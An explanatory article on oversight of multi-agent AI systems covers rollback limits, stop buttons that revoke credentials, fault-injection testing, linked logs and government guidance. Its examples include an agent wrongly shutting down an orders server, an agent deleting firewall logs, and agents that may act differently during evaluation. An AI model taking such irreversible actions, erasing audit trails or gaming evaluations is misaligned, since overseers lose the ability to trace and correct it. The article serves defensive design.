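Making changes in stages gives people time to notice a mistake. The fixing agent could first disconnect the server from the network for five minutes, with a timer that reconnects it automatically. If nothing fails, it could switch the server off but keep its data for a month before deleting it. Engineers sometimes call this a scream test, because they wait to hear who complains. A test at 11 a.m. would quickly produce failed orders, but one at 3 a.m. would miss the problem, as the scan did. A month may be too short for a machine that the company uses only to prepare its annual accounts.

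### Rolling back and shutting down

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It works well for settings and software versions, but it can't undo what happened while the wrong version was running.

| Action | What rollback restores | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the orders server | The server | Sales to customers who went elsewhere |
| Deleting a database | Data saved in the latest backup | Anything newer, unless another record exists |
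| Giving an employee too much access | The earlier permissions | The privacy of data the employee has already read |
| E-mailing private data to an outsider | Nothing | The secrecy of the data |
| Paying a false invoice | Nothing automatically | The money, unless the recipient returns it |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest classifying each action by its likely impact, its likelihood and whether it can be reversed. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. A waiting period, like the 48 hours that Railway's website gave customers to undo a deletion, can make an otherwise permanent action reversible for a time.

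Restarting the orders server doesn't correct the information that led to the shutdown, so the next run of the chain may shut the server down again. A complete rollback would also correct the inventory, the ranking, any queued plans and the agents' saved notes.

Sometimes a company has to stop its agents before it knows what went wrong. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says companies should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately, as Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports. In a chain of agents, stopping the orchestrator may not be enough, because its sub-agents could still be running and messages waiting in a queue could start new ones.

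A more reliable method is to cancel the credentials of the first agent and of every agent that received access from it, which the record of delegations lists. Each tool then has to check that a credential is still valid before every action. If tools instead trust a credential until it expires, and it lasts 15 minutes, an agent that takes 600 actions an hour could take another 150 after someone presses the stop button. The drawback of checking every time is that agents can't work at all when the central service that checks credentials is down.

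Stopping the agents must also leave machines in a safe state. An agent that loses access halfway through an update may leave a server unable to run either the old or the new version of the software. Software outside the agents' control should therefore be able to finish or reverse a change already under way.

A company has this much control only over agents it runs itself. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent; several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can control the whole; or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company can cancel its own agent's credentials in all three, but it can't recall a message that a supplier's agent is already acting on. The NCSC advises companies to make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent is contacting them, so they know whom to call.

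### Planting faults in the whole chain

Each of these measures may work on its own but fail when the company combines them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents in a simulated environment before deployment. This includes chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

To test the five-agent chain, engineers could copy the inventory and a few dozen machines into an isolated network and add a fault to each run. One run might put a wrong status in a single message, and another might put the same wrong status in the shared inventory. Others might remove the date from a scan, deliver a message twice, stop the ranking agent halfway or make a tool report success after a failure. The wrong entries should resemble errors the agents could plausibly make.

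For each run, the engineers would record which agents accepted the fault, which check caught it, how long that took and whether rollback restored everything. They should include runs without any fault, since that is the only way to measure false alarms. They should also switch off one defence at a time, which is how Xie and colleagues learned that their layer needs to block claims as well as detect them.

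A short series of tests can't prove that a dangerous failure is rare. If 100 runs with planted faults lead to no wrong shutdowns, the true rate could still be 3%, because a chain with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a wrong shutdown (0.97^100). The agencies also caution that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The copy should therefore resemble the real network closely, and the company should repeat some harmless tests on the live system.

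Engineers also need to test the stop button. They can start a long job with several sub-agents, press the button, and count the actions the agents still take.

### Finding the first error in the logs

Suppose the shutdown happens anyway, and an investigator has to trace it back to the scanning agent's guess. A search for "unused test machine" could miss the ranking agent's record, because that agent wrote only "unused".

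The company can avoid this problem by numbering every entry and listing in each one the numbers of the entries it relied on. The investigator could then trace the shutdown request back in four look-ups to the scanning agent's note, which still contains the word "probably".

If the logs lack such links, software may be able to reconstruct them. The protective layer by Xie and colleagues can also process old messages, including those from systems that never used it. It splits the messages into claims, works out which depend on which, and looks for the agent that introduced a false one. Another method, REPA, found the disabled agent 77% of the time in the researchers' test, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Comparing only the change at each agent found the disabled one 43% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 23%.

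The earliest suspicious entry may not have caused the shutdown. Engineers can check whether it did by running the later agents on a copy of the system, once with the wrong entry and once with the corrected one, as in the planted-error experiments.

Agents should not be able to alter the logs that investigators use to trace errors. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. They also note that complete logs are large and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find. If related entries are linked, an investigator can follow the links and skip the rest.

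The agencies suggest that investigators also look for causes in the wider system. For the orders server, one question would be why the company never named a new owner when the engineer left. Correcting the scanning agent's label would fix one entry, but a rule that every machine must have a current owner would help with every entry.

### What official guidance asks for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is non-binding advice. Its disclaimer describes the material as general, and the NSA (2026), one of the two American agencies behind it, classes it as an information sheet. Besides the controls on access, logs and testing, the guidance recommends that companies use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expand the agents' access gradually.

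Taken literally, that would rule out the fixing agent, since shutting down servers across a network is not low-risk. The company could still use the other four agents and have an engineer carry out the plan. This would slow repairs, but British security officials also want companies to fix weaknesses within hours.

The agencies support their advice with invented scenarios and established security principles. They don't report experiments that measure how much each control helps, and they acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents are still developing. The incidents at Amazon and PocketOS are good evidence for some controls, such as narrow permissions. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate risk and having redundant agents check one another's outputs. These recommendations look weaker because models tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra agents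 add little protection unless they look at different evidence.

The NCSC published its advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim advice that formal guidance will replace, so it doesn't bind anyone either. According to Professional Security, it is based on the NCSC's own research. It differs from the May document mainly in emphasis. The NCSC asks companies to decide how much autonomy to give an agent and how much risk to accept, then add safeguards where a failure would exceed that limit. Agents should always run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that controls which systems they can contact.

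A sandbox would have helped most in cases like the Medicare intrusion, where an agent went somewhere it should not have. It would help less with the orders server, because the fixing agent has to reach the company's machines to do its job. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security, says companies tend to overlook the cost of monitoring agents. The NCSC wants companies to monitor agents as they monitor users, and agents work nights and weekends without asking permission.

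The NCSC has separate advice on which security tasks to automate. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the safest first. The safest actions often involve advising a person rather than changing a system. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says researchers still need to find ways to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. One of his examples is using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. The company would need much the same proof before letting an agent switch off a server that seems to have no users.
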